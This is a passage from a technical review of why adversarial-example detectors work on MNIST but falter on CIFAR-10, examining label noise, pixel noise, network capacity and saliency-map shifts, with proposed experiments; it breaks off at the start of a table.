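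With little pixel noise, the copies were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and attacks mostly failed. With more noise, the network could tell the copies apart and memorise them. Attacks then succeeded much more often, sometimes while the error on clean test images stayed near zero. Pixel noise and label noise can thus do more harm together than either alone.

The team also gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set. As the share of random labels grew, errors under attack rose sharply, and much faster than errors on clean test images.

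*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate values for a similar test on CIFAR-10. With a label noise rate of 10%, an attack of about 1 brightness level was enough to cause errors on 80% of images. With a rate of 70%, about a quarter of a level had the same effect.

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose the images fall into $N$ small, equally common groups, each containing a single class, and a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong. With enough training images, every group will probably contain at least one with a wrong label. If the classifier fits all the training labels, each image in a group then has a wrong answer nearby. The number of training images needed is

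$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that some group has no wrong label. For 100 groups and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 7,600 images if 10% of labels are wrong, but 141,000 if 0.54% are wrong. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and surely more than 100 such groups, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it.

Paleka and Sanyal proved a version without the assumption about groups, but a simple application to MNIST would require more than $10^{784}$ training images. They conclude that the damage seen in experiments must depend on how neural networks fill in the space between training images. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noisy data can make a model highly vulnerable even when the true function is robust.

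In the two-image experiment, adversarial examples clustered near mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. This could mislead a kernel density detector, because an attacked 0 that the network classifies as a 1 would lie close to other 0s labelled as 1s. The effect should be small at realistic error rates. If 27 of a class's 5,000 training images are mislabelled, they can add at most 0.0054 to the density, which matters only if clean images also have very low densities.

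Human labelling errors seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that three people had relabelled. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of images, but a network trained on the majority labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate made the network clearly more vulnerable.

This is strong evidence against label noise as the main cause of the gap. If human errors at a rate of 9% barely affect robustness, the 0.54% rate that Northcutt and colleagues found probably has very little effect. But the test measured the classifier's robustness, and a detector might respond differently.

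Paleka and Sanyal attribute the result to which images people mislabel. A wrong label can make all similar images vulnerable to attack, so it can do much more harm on a typical cat than on a strange picture with few neighbours. They found that the mislabelled images were less typical than average. Experiments with random labels on MNIST may therefore overstate the harm from real mistakes.

Sanyal and colleagues point out that removing wrong labels would not make a network robust. Adversarial training does not completely fix label noise. When they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 images, an adversarially trained network did not fit 997 of the training labels, 994 of them randomised, so it must still have learned most of the wrong labels.

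### Ambiguous and atypical images

The program that Northcutt and colleagues used also flagged 85 correctly labeled images on MNIST and 221 on CIFAR-10, or 0.9% and 2.2% of the test images. The networks used for the two datasets differed, but the counts suggest that CIFAR-10 has more pictures that are hard to classify. These pictures could use up some of the false alarms a detector is allowed and force a laxer threshold. Nobody seems to have checked whether they are the ones that detectors wrongly flag.

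Such images can also affect the choice of training method. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training tends not to learn unusual or wrongly labelled training images. It therefore loses some real variety along with the errors. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on clean test images was 92.8% with a small training attack and 81.6% with a larger one, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

Ambiguity is unlikely to be what makes attacks possible. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task where the true boundary between classes was known. Ordinary mistakes were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When attacks were limited to images that belonged to the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones were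 mostly near the true boundary.

### Errors under random noise

Adding noise to test images can show how easy a classifier is to attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose decision boundary is flat. If random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes errors on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of

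$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further away, at $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 5.5$. Random noise spreads in all directions and very little of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

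Real networks have curved boundaries, but the formula gave roughly the right distance for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images the team tested. So a few errors under heavy noise are a sign that much smaller attacks will work.

MNIST classifiers tolerate noise much better than CIFAR-10 classifiers. An ordinary MNIST network trained without noise got 96.9% of images right at $\sigma = 0.3$. A CIFAR-10 network got only 62.2% right at $\sigma = 0.25$, even though it was trained with that much noise. This suggests that adding noise to MNIST would not make it behave like CIFAR-10 unless the noise was very strong.

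Training on noisy images with correct labels also made networks harder to fool in the team's tests, and it reduced false alarms on CIFAR-10 for Zhang and colleagues' detector. If CIFAR-10 already contains pixel noise, that noise may make the classifier slightly more robust, whereas the noise explanation requires it to make the classifier less robust. Pixel noise could still hurt detection by forcing a laxer threshold.

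On MNIST, a network that resists attacks does not always resist noise. One adversarially trained network resisted small attacks but classified only 78.2% of images correctly with noise at $\sigma = 0.3$, far fewer than the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round pixels towards black or white, which works against small changes but not large ones.

Pixel noise that people barely notice can affect a classifier. Ford and colleagues added strong random noise to ImageNet photographs and tested a network trained to cope with noise. Its accuracy was 57% on the noisy images but 10% after those images were JPEG-compressed, although the two versions looked almost the same. A detector that uses the network's inner layers might also react to compression, but this test did not include such a detector.

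### How to test the noise explanation

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have added noise to MNIST, or removed noisy images from CIFAR-10, and then rerun the detectors. Existing experiments test classifiers, and the detector comparisons change the whole dataset at once.

A direct test could use several versions of MNIST:

1. Add pixel noise with standard deviations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels to separate copies of the dataset, keeping the black backgrounds.
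2. Make another copy with sharp photographs behind the digits and no added noise.
3. In further copies, leave the images alone but change 0.5% or 9% of the training labels, once at random and once on the least typical digits.
4. Train the same network on every version, reset each detector to the same false positive rate, and run the same attacks. Repeat the attacks with budgets chosen to leave every classifier with the same accuracy.

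If pixel noise is the cause, detection should get worse on the first set of copies, even at low noise levels, whereas clutter should make it worse on the copy with photographs. A large drop after changing 0.5% of labels would be a reason to reconsider the label noise explanation.

Mild pixel noise would probably not be enough to hide an attack. If MNIST's black border varied with a standard deviation of 2 levels, a change of 32 levels would still be 16 standard deviations, and a change of 8 levels would be 4. In a photograph, the detector can't predict the clean pixel values exactly, and that uncertainty can be much larger than the noise.

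On CIFAR-10, researchers could remove the training images whose labels people disagree about, retrain the classifier and the detectors, and test them on an unchanged test set. They would need to compare the results with a run that removes the same number of images at random, since a smaller training set can itself weaken a classifier.

Removing pixel noise from CIFAR-10 is harder because smoothing also erases real detail. A fair test would need new photographs, with many exposures of each scene. Averaging the exposures would remove most of the sensor noise but keep real detail, such as a fence behind a horse.

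## Network capacity and over-parameterisation

If noise and wrong labels explain little of the gap, the classifier could be the cause. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that detectors may perform poorly outside MNIST because the networks are "very complex" or "very over-parametrized". They treat these as one problem, but a network can have either property without the other.

### Depth, weights and spare capacity

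A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Capacity is hard to measure directly, so most studies use the parameter count, the number of adjustable weights. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a network over-parameterised if it has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. As a rule of thumb, fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ weights. The word "complex" more naturally describes a network's depth, the number of layers that an image passes through in turn.

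For example, an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units has about 8 million weights, or more than 130 for each of the 60,000 training images. A much deeper classifier, with 20 convolutional layers of sixteen 3×3 filters each, has only about 44,000, fewer than one per image.

Spare capacity also depends on the data. MNIST's clean, similar-looking digits are easier to fit than CIFAR-10's varied photographs, so a network with a million weights may have more spare capacity on MNIST.

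### The argument step by step

Aldahdooh and colleagues do not spell out how a large network would make detection harder, but their remarks suggest an argument with four steps:

1. The CIFAR-10 classifier has more spare capacity than the MNIST classifier.
2. Spare capacity lets a network rely on details that have nothing to do with the object, such as the texture of the background.
3. An attacker can change a prediction that relies on such details by altering them slightly.
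4. Slight alterations are hard to detect.

All four steps must hold for the argument to explain the gap. The fourth holds for MagNet, but feature squeezing and DNR did only slightly better on CIFAR-10 when perturbations were larger. The second and third steps together predict that larger networks are easier to fool, and several teams have tested this prediction.

The review cites *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that over-parameterised networks rely on the wrong parts of an image. But in that paper's experiments on network size, larger networks were harder to fool, which is evidence against that claim.

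### The classifiers in the review

The review lists the layers of its classifiers, which is enough to work out their parameter counts. The counts for MNIST and SVHN depend on whether each convolution pads the edges of its input, so the table gives both counts, with the unpadded one first. The CIFAR-10 network must use padding because its layers would otherwise shrink a 32×32 image to nothing.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
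|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Filters in each | 32, 32, 64, 64 | 32, 32, 64, 64 | 64, 64, 128, 128, 256, 256, 512 |
| Fully connected hidden layers | 256 and 256 units | 512 and 128 units | 512 units |
| Weights | 0.40 or 0.94 million | 0.95 or 2.2 million | 3.4 million |
| Weights per training image | 7 or 16 | 13 or 30 | 68 |
| Mean detection rate | 79.6% | 50.9% | 46.6% |

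All three networks are over-parameterised by the rule of thumb, including the one for MNIST, where detectors work well. The CIFAR-10 network has four to ten times as many weights per training image as the MNIST network, which fits the first step of the argument. But the CIFAR-10 network also uses dropout in four places instead of one, and dropout limits how much of its capacity a network can use to memorise images.

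The networks used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in number of weights, depth and training techniques, and the images differ too. Comparing one network per dataset can't show which of these differences lowered the detection rate.

The SVHN results are weak evidence against capacity as the main cause. From MNIST to SVHN, the number of weights per image roughly doubles, the depth stays the same, and mean detection falls by 29 points. From SVHN to CIFAR-10, the number of weights per image at least doubles again, the network gains three convolutional layers, and detection falls by only 4 points. If capacity were the main cause, the second drop should be much larger. The evidence is weak because the attack budgets also changed between MNIST and SVHN.

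### Experiments on network size

Madry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. With ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the allowed perturbations were small.

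Making a network larger did not by itself protect it from attack. After ordinary training, a larger MNIST network with 32 and 64 filters classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% of images attacked using FGSM with a budget of about 77 pixel levels.

Network size mattered more in training on PGD examples than in ordinary training. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A simple boundary may be enough to separate two classes of images, but a robust classifier must also keep the region around each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and therefore more capacity.

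*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) is more directly relevant because its networks, like the classifiers in the review, had ordinary training. Borji trained 26 small convolutional networks, with between about 10,000 and a million weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. On each dataset, average accuracy on clean and attacked images rose with network size and then levelled off.

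Part of that rise comes from larger networks being more accurate to begin with. When Borji divided the results by each network's clean accuracy, the trend weakened but did not disappear. Some large networks were also less robust than smaller ones.

A large network can appear more robust than it is if the attack works badly on it. PGD, for instance, can miss adversarial examples if the slope of the loss is uninformative or the step size is wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked their attacks for six known kinds of failure and repeated the tests with AutoAttack. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths. In all three cases, the larger networks were more robust, even at sizes where extra weights no longer improved clean accuracy.

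They also estimated how steep each network was. A provable upper limit on the Lipschitz constant was too loose to be useful and did not fall meaningfully with size. An estimate from the slopes around test images fell as the fully connected and residual networks became more robust. They do not report the same pattern for the convolutional network on MNIST.

Some evidence conflicts with this. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) tested a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, the same layout as the review's MNIST classifier. Widening the network made it more robust to attacks that follow the gradient, but more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. This is a serious objection because the capacity argument is about small changes. However, AutoAttack also includes an attack that minimises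 the change, and Gupta and colleagues still found larger networks more robust.

Gupta and colleagues also cite Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who suggested that over-parameterisation can make networks rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. The second step of the argument may therefore be right in some cases. But a large network that relies on backgrounds may still need a larger perturbation to change its prediction than a small network does.

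Larger models also give mixed results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success on image models fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and altered photographs, not the small, optimised changes that detectors usually face. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the general benefit of size as weak. Among three text-scoring models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the middle-sized one was generally the most robust, and one attack worked better the larger the model was.

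Most of the image experiments changed width and kept depth fixed or nearly fixed. They are evidence against the claim that spare weights make networks fragile, but much weaker evidence about depth. A theoretical paper by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) calls width "the good" and depth "the bad" in its title.

### Why a smooth fit needs many weights

A theorem offers one reason why larger networks can be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions that fit noisy labels more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. With $n$ training examples, $d$ input values per example and $p$ weights, the Lipschitz constant $L$ of such a function must be at least of the order of

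$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The full bound also has a factor that depends on how much of the noise the function fits, and it leaves out constants and logarithms. The core of the proof is a counting argument, which is simplest when the labels are random, with about half of them +1 and half −1:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, which means that a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The function can therefore give one of the two labels on only a tiny share of inputs, at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
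2. To fit all the data, it must give that rare label correctly on about half of the $n$ examples. The probability of this is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.
3. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$.
4. This probability is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound above.

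With a million weights, the bound for MNIST is

$$\sqrt{\frac{60{,}000 \times 784}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 6.9$$

and for CIFAR-10 it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000 \times 3{,}072}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 12.4$$

A CIFAR-10 network would need about 3.3 million weights to bring its bound down to the MNIST figure. In this theory, a CIFAR-10 classifier is more likely to be fragile because it has too few weights than because it has too many.

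The review's CIFAR-10 network has 3.4 million parameters. At the networks' actual sizes, the bound is about 6.7 for CIFAR-10 and between 7 and 11 for MNIST, depending on padding, so it gives no reason to expect the CIFAR-10 network to be steeper than the MNIST one.

These figures are only rough, for several reasons:

- The bound is a minimum. A network with plenty of weights can be smooth, but training may still produce a steep one.
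- It applies only to networks that fit label noise, and both datasets have few wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the hard part of the task as noise, which would be an error of a few percent on MNIST.
- It depends on the scale of the inputs, which differs between the datasets.
- Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. With the intrinsic dimensions of 13 and 26 that Pope and colleagues estimated, the bounds at a million weights fall to about 0.9 for MNIST and 1.1 for CIFAR-10.

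Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with the MNIST results of Madry and colleagues, an exercise they call highly speculative. In those results, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the theorem predicts that a robust network needs between 1 and 10 million weights. This overlaps with the observed range and is closer to it than the rule of one weight per training image.

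Later work questions how general the bound is. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a smooth fit may need far fewer than $nd$ weights when the data do not satisfy isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bound for general data that grows as $n^{1/d}$ and does not depend on the number of weights. With intrinsic dimensions of 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10 as $d$, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2.3 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which reverses the original bound's order of the two datasets. The theory therefore does not reliably predict which dataset has the steeper classifier.

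The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers. Multiplying every class score by ten makes the constant ten times as large but doesn't change any prediction or the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead used the average distance from an image to the decision boundary.

They proved a similar law for this distance, also assuming isoperimetry. If a classifier fits noisy labels with only about as many weights as training examples, its average distance to the boundary must be small, and a large distance requires on the order of $nd$ weights. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width. For the capacity argument to hold, it would have to shrink, because an attacker must make a larger change when the boundary is further away.

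### Changing the network under a detector

A classifier that is harder to fool does not always make attacks easier to detect, so experiments with detectors matter more. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a network swap in an appendix, where they tested their margin-based detectors on a second network for each dataset. They used BIM attacks, with 500 adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones. Both detectors caught every attack on the new networks. The table compares the simpler detector's false positive rates with those from the main experiments.

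| L2 budget | MNIST, LeNet-5 | MNIST, VGG-style network | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | not tested | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | not tested | 29.4% | 29.7% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | not tested | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 1.0 | 17.0% | 7.5% | 99.6% | not tested |
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 26.1% | not tested | not tested |

Changing the network had much less effect than changing the dataset. At a budget of 0.5, the two MNIST networks differed by less than 6 points and the two CIFAR-10 networks by about 2, but the datasets were more than 80 points apart. On MNIST, replacing LeNet-5, a very small early network, with a VGG-style network reduced false alarms at budgets of 0.5 and 1.0.

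On MNIST at a budget of 1.5, the second version of the detector had a false positive rate of 28.0% with LeNet-5 and 54.2% with the VGG-style network. The choice of network can therefore matter on MNIST, but only at three times the budget at which the false positive rate was already above 90% with both CIFAR-10 networks.

This is still not a full swap of networks between the two datasets. The MNIST network is similar in style to VGG16 but not identical, and no network as small as LeNet-5 was tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 comparison is between two large networks, so it can't show whether a small one would make detection easier. The earlier results also showed that this detector's false positive rate mostly measures how easy the classifier is to fool. Adversarial training cut that rate by about two thirds on CIFAR-10 without adding any weights to VGG16, so the number of weights can't be the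 whole cause.

In a separate experiment, a much larger network did not lower detection. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, applied their detector to a six-layer MNIST classifier with 1.2 million weights and a 34-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 15 million. At each layer, the detector finds the five training images with the most similar internal values and assigns the input their most common label. For a clean image, this label usually settles in the later layers. An adversarial example starts near its true class and must end near the wrong one, so its label often changes late.

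The detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 91% of the time on MNIST and 92% of the time on CIFAR-10. Among images that the CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled correctly, the figure was 95%. Detection was slightly better on CIFAR-10 even though its network had about 15 times as many weights per training image. Depth may help this kind of detector by giving it more layers in which to detect a switch.

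The detector's score on CIFAR-10 was also almost unrelated to the size of the perturbation, with a correlation of 0.009, so small perturbations are not hard for every detector to spot. But the network again changed along with the dataset, and so did the attack settings. Both tests used Carlini-Wagner, with 200 steps on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 attack also required the wrong class to lead by a set margin. The result shows that good detection is possible on CIFAR-10 with a large, deep network, but it can't isolate the effect of network size.

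### How to separate the network from the dataset

The simplest proper test would train each of the review's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on both datasets, giving four combinations. If the larger network still gave a mean detection rate near 80% on MNIST, and the smaller one a rate near 47% on CIFAR-10, the gap would come from the dataset. If those two rates were swapped, it would come from the network. Rojas's ResNet-18 tests already cover part of such a grid, and most of those detectors still did much worse on CIFAR-10 against equally damaging attacks.

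A fuller test could follow Borji's design, with the same family of networks on every dataset, but add detectors:

1. Pad the MNIST digits to 32×32 and copy them into three colour channels, so that every network has the same number of weights on each dataset.
2. Vary width at a fixed depth, from about 10,000 weights to 10 million. Then vary depth while keeping the number of weights roughly constant.
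3. For each dataset and depth, find the narrowest network that can fit the training labels perfectly. Describe the other networks as multiples of that size, which is a better measure of spare capacity than the raw count.
4. Train each network several times from different starting weights, since Borji found exceptions to the trend even after averaging five runs.
5. Match the false positive rates and attack budgets as in the noise test proposed earlier.
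6. Score the detectors on images that all the networks classify correctly, because a small network will make more ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10.

If over-parameterisation is the cause, detection should get worse on both datasets as spare capacity grows, and most of the gap should close between networks with the same multiple of the capacity they need. If depth is the cause, detection should get worse with added layers, even when the number of weights stays the same. NSS and MagNet would be useful controls because the review tested them on pixels alone, so changing the network should not affect their scores if the attacked images stay the same.

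## Changes in the image regions that drive a prediction

Aldahdooh and colleagues also suggest that detection depends on which parts of an image drive the prediction and how much an attack changes them. Papers on this subject often call those parts the network's "attention". The word usually refers to the regions that an attribution map highlights, not to the attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers compute attribution maps after the network has made its prediction, and different methods can give different maps for the same image.

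### How to compute the maps

The simplest map is backpropagation saliency, the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. If a two-pixel classifier computes the score $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, its saliency map is (3, −0.5) for every image, because a small change to the first pixel affects the score six times as much as the same change to the second.

Guided backpropagation is a variant that gives cleaner pictures. Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Guided backpropagation also sets negative slopes to zero as they pass back through these units.

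Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a coarser map based on the last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a stack of grids called feature maps, and each grid records where one learned pattern occurs in the image. For a class $c$ with logit $y^c$, Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average slope of the logit over the map's $Z$ cells:

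$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the layer has just two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the class "cat", the slopes over the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The slopes over the second map average −1. The top-left cell gets $0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 0 = 2$, and the bottom-left cell gets −3, which becomes 0. If the weights for "dog" are 0.2 and 1, the same feature maps give a different picture:

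$$L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 1.4\\ 3 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The brightest cell moves from the top left to the bottom left, although the image and the feature maps are the same. So part of the shift between the map for "cat" on a clean image and the map for "dog" on the attacked image comes from the change of class.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. On a photograph of a tiger cat, Grad-CAM marks roughly where the cat is and guided backpropagation adds details such as its stripes.

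A more direct way to find the important regions is to cover parts of the image and measure how much the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the results of this method with several attribution maps on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even the better maps are only a rough guide to what the network relies on.

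### The claim about MNIST and CIFAR-10

Aldahdooh and colleagues computed saliency, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM maps for images from both datasets. They call their saliency method "a variant of the deconvolution approach", which fits guided backpropagation better than the plain slope. On MNIST, the salient regions stayed mostly on the digit. On CIFAR-10, they spread beyond the object into the texture around it, which the team thinks could distract the classifier. (The team blames over-parameterised networks for relying on regions outside the salient ones.)

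Most detectors rely on a clear difference between the values that adversarial and clean images produce in the network's layers. According to the paper, detection becomes "much harder" when the guided Grad-CAM map is only "slightly changed from the clean one". By this reasoning, an attack should be easier to detect the more it shifts the regions that drive the prediction.

The team's remark that small perturbations strongly affect these regions on CIFAR-10 suggests the opposite. The two ideas are compatible only if the wide spread of the salient regions makes the classifier so easy to fool that attackers can use perturbations tiny enough to leave the map almost unchanged. But that would contradict the team's remark.

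The evidence is four figures with a few example images. The team did not measure how much the maps changed on either dataset, or check whether the detectors missed the images whose maps changed least.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Two of the three kinds of map also have a problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains the network's predictions should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned.

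Randomizing a network's weights changed its plain saliency and Grad-CAM maps, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The results were similar for a large ImageNet network and for small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but on MNIST, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same problem with maps that multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The shape of a 3 remained visible in the map of a network trained on randomised data.

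Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter. In that network, the slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, which makes the edge visible in the map.

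This offers another explanation for the contrast between the datasets. The only edges in an MNIST image are those of the digit, while photographs also have edges in the background, such as grass, branches and fences. An edge detector would highlight only the digit on MNIST but would highlight the background too on CIFAR-10, whatever the classifier had learned. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have run the randomisation test on the classifiers in the review, but it makes the saliency pictures weak evidence of what those classifiers rely on.

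If guided Grad-CAM mostly traces the edges in an image, the claim about small shifts is also partly circular. A small perturbation barely changes the edges, so it would barely change the map. A slight change in the map would then indicate little more than a small perturbation.

Later papers have questioned the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task affects the result, and finds that guided and plain backpropagation do equally well on specially designed tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the weights, but does not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights.

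Other work supports the original result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the slopes unmodified was sensitive to random weights, whereas guided backpropagation modifies them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still describes guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors. The criticism makes it less certain that guided maps don't depend on the network in any setting, but it doesn't show that they are reliable on CIFAR-10. Plain Grad-CAM is the safer choice for measuring a shift.

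### Do attacks move the important regions?

In one example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until a network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability of almost zero.

Other papers report that attacks do change which regions the saliency map highlights. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) bases its detector on the premise that the Grad-CAM region of an adversarial image can lie away from the main object. In the examples in *CausAdv* (2024), heatmaps of clean images highlight relevant regions, while those of adversarial images highlight nothing meaningful. The papers may disagree because of which class they compute the map for, since the map for the original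 class can stay in place while the map for the new class looks very different.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compared the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images using L2 distance and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The maps stayed very similar under the DeepFool attack.

If a small shift in the map made an attack hard to detect, DeepFool should be among the hardest attacks to detect. In the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the eight detectors caught an average of 59% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for all attacks. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because the two papers used different networks and DeepFool's perturbations in the review may have been unusually large.

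SSIM may also make maps look more stable than they are. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of their ImageNet network, Grad-CAM scored about as high on SSIM as the two guided methods, even though it did better on the randomisation test overall.

A deployed detector doesn't have the clean original image, so it can't measure how far the map has shifted. It can check whether the map looks unusual, and a small shift helps the attacker pass that check. But it can also check whether the map fits the predicted label. If an attack changes the label from "cat" to "dog" but leaves a map typical of cats, the mismatch reveals the attack.

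Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, built a CIFAR-10 detector on this second idea. A small network produces a mask of the most important pixels, meaning those whose replacement with noise raises the classifier's loss most. Another network is trained to guess the class from the mask alone. The detector flags an image if that guess differs from the classifier's prediction.

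The masks of clean and attacked images looked very similar. After an attack, the mask network still gave the same class for 86.3% of FGSM examples, 87.8% of JSMA examples and 99.7% of Carlini-Wagner examples. JSMA uses slopes to choose a few pixels and changes them a lot. Because the masks had changed so little, the detector caught 88% of the FGSM attacks, 96% of the JSMA attacks and 86% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

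However, the detector also flagged about 39% of clean images. Guessing the class from the mask worked for only 60% of images, while the image classifier was 82% accurate. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the images with correct masks, the detector made no mistakes, but this filtering requires knowing the right answers, so it can't be used in practice. The masks also came from a separate network that the attacks did not target, so their stability doesn't prove that the classifier still relied on the same regions.

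### Detectors that use saliency or occlusion

Only one of the attribution-based detectors discussed here has results that can be compared across the two datasets. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) computed plain saliency maps for clean and attacked images, then trained a network to distinguish the two groups using both the image and its map. Across four attacks, the network detected 99% to 100% of adversarial examples on MNIST, with at most 1% false alarms, and 91% to 98% on CIFAR-10, with 2% to 9% false alarms.

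This gap is far smaller than the 33-point average in the review. The team also varied the size of three attacks in four steps. The table shows the accuracy of detectors trained and tested on attacks of the same size.

| Attack size | FGSM, MNIST | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | Iterative L∞, MNIST | Iterative L∞, CIFAR-10 | Iterative L2, MNIST | Iterative L2, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
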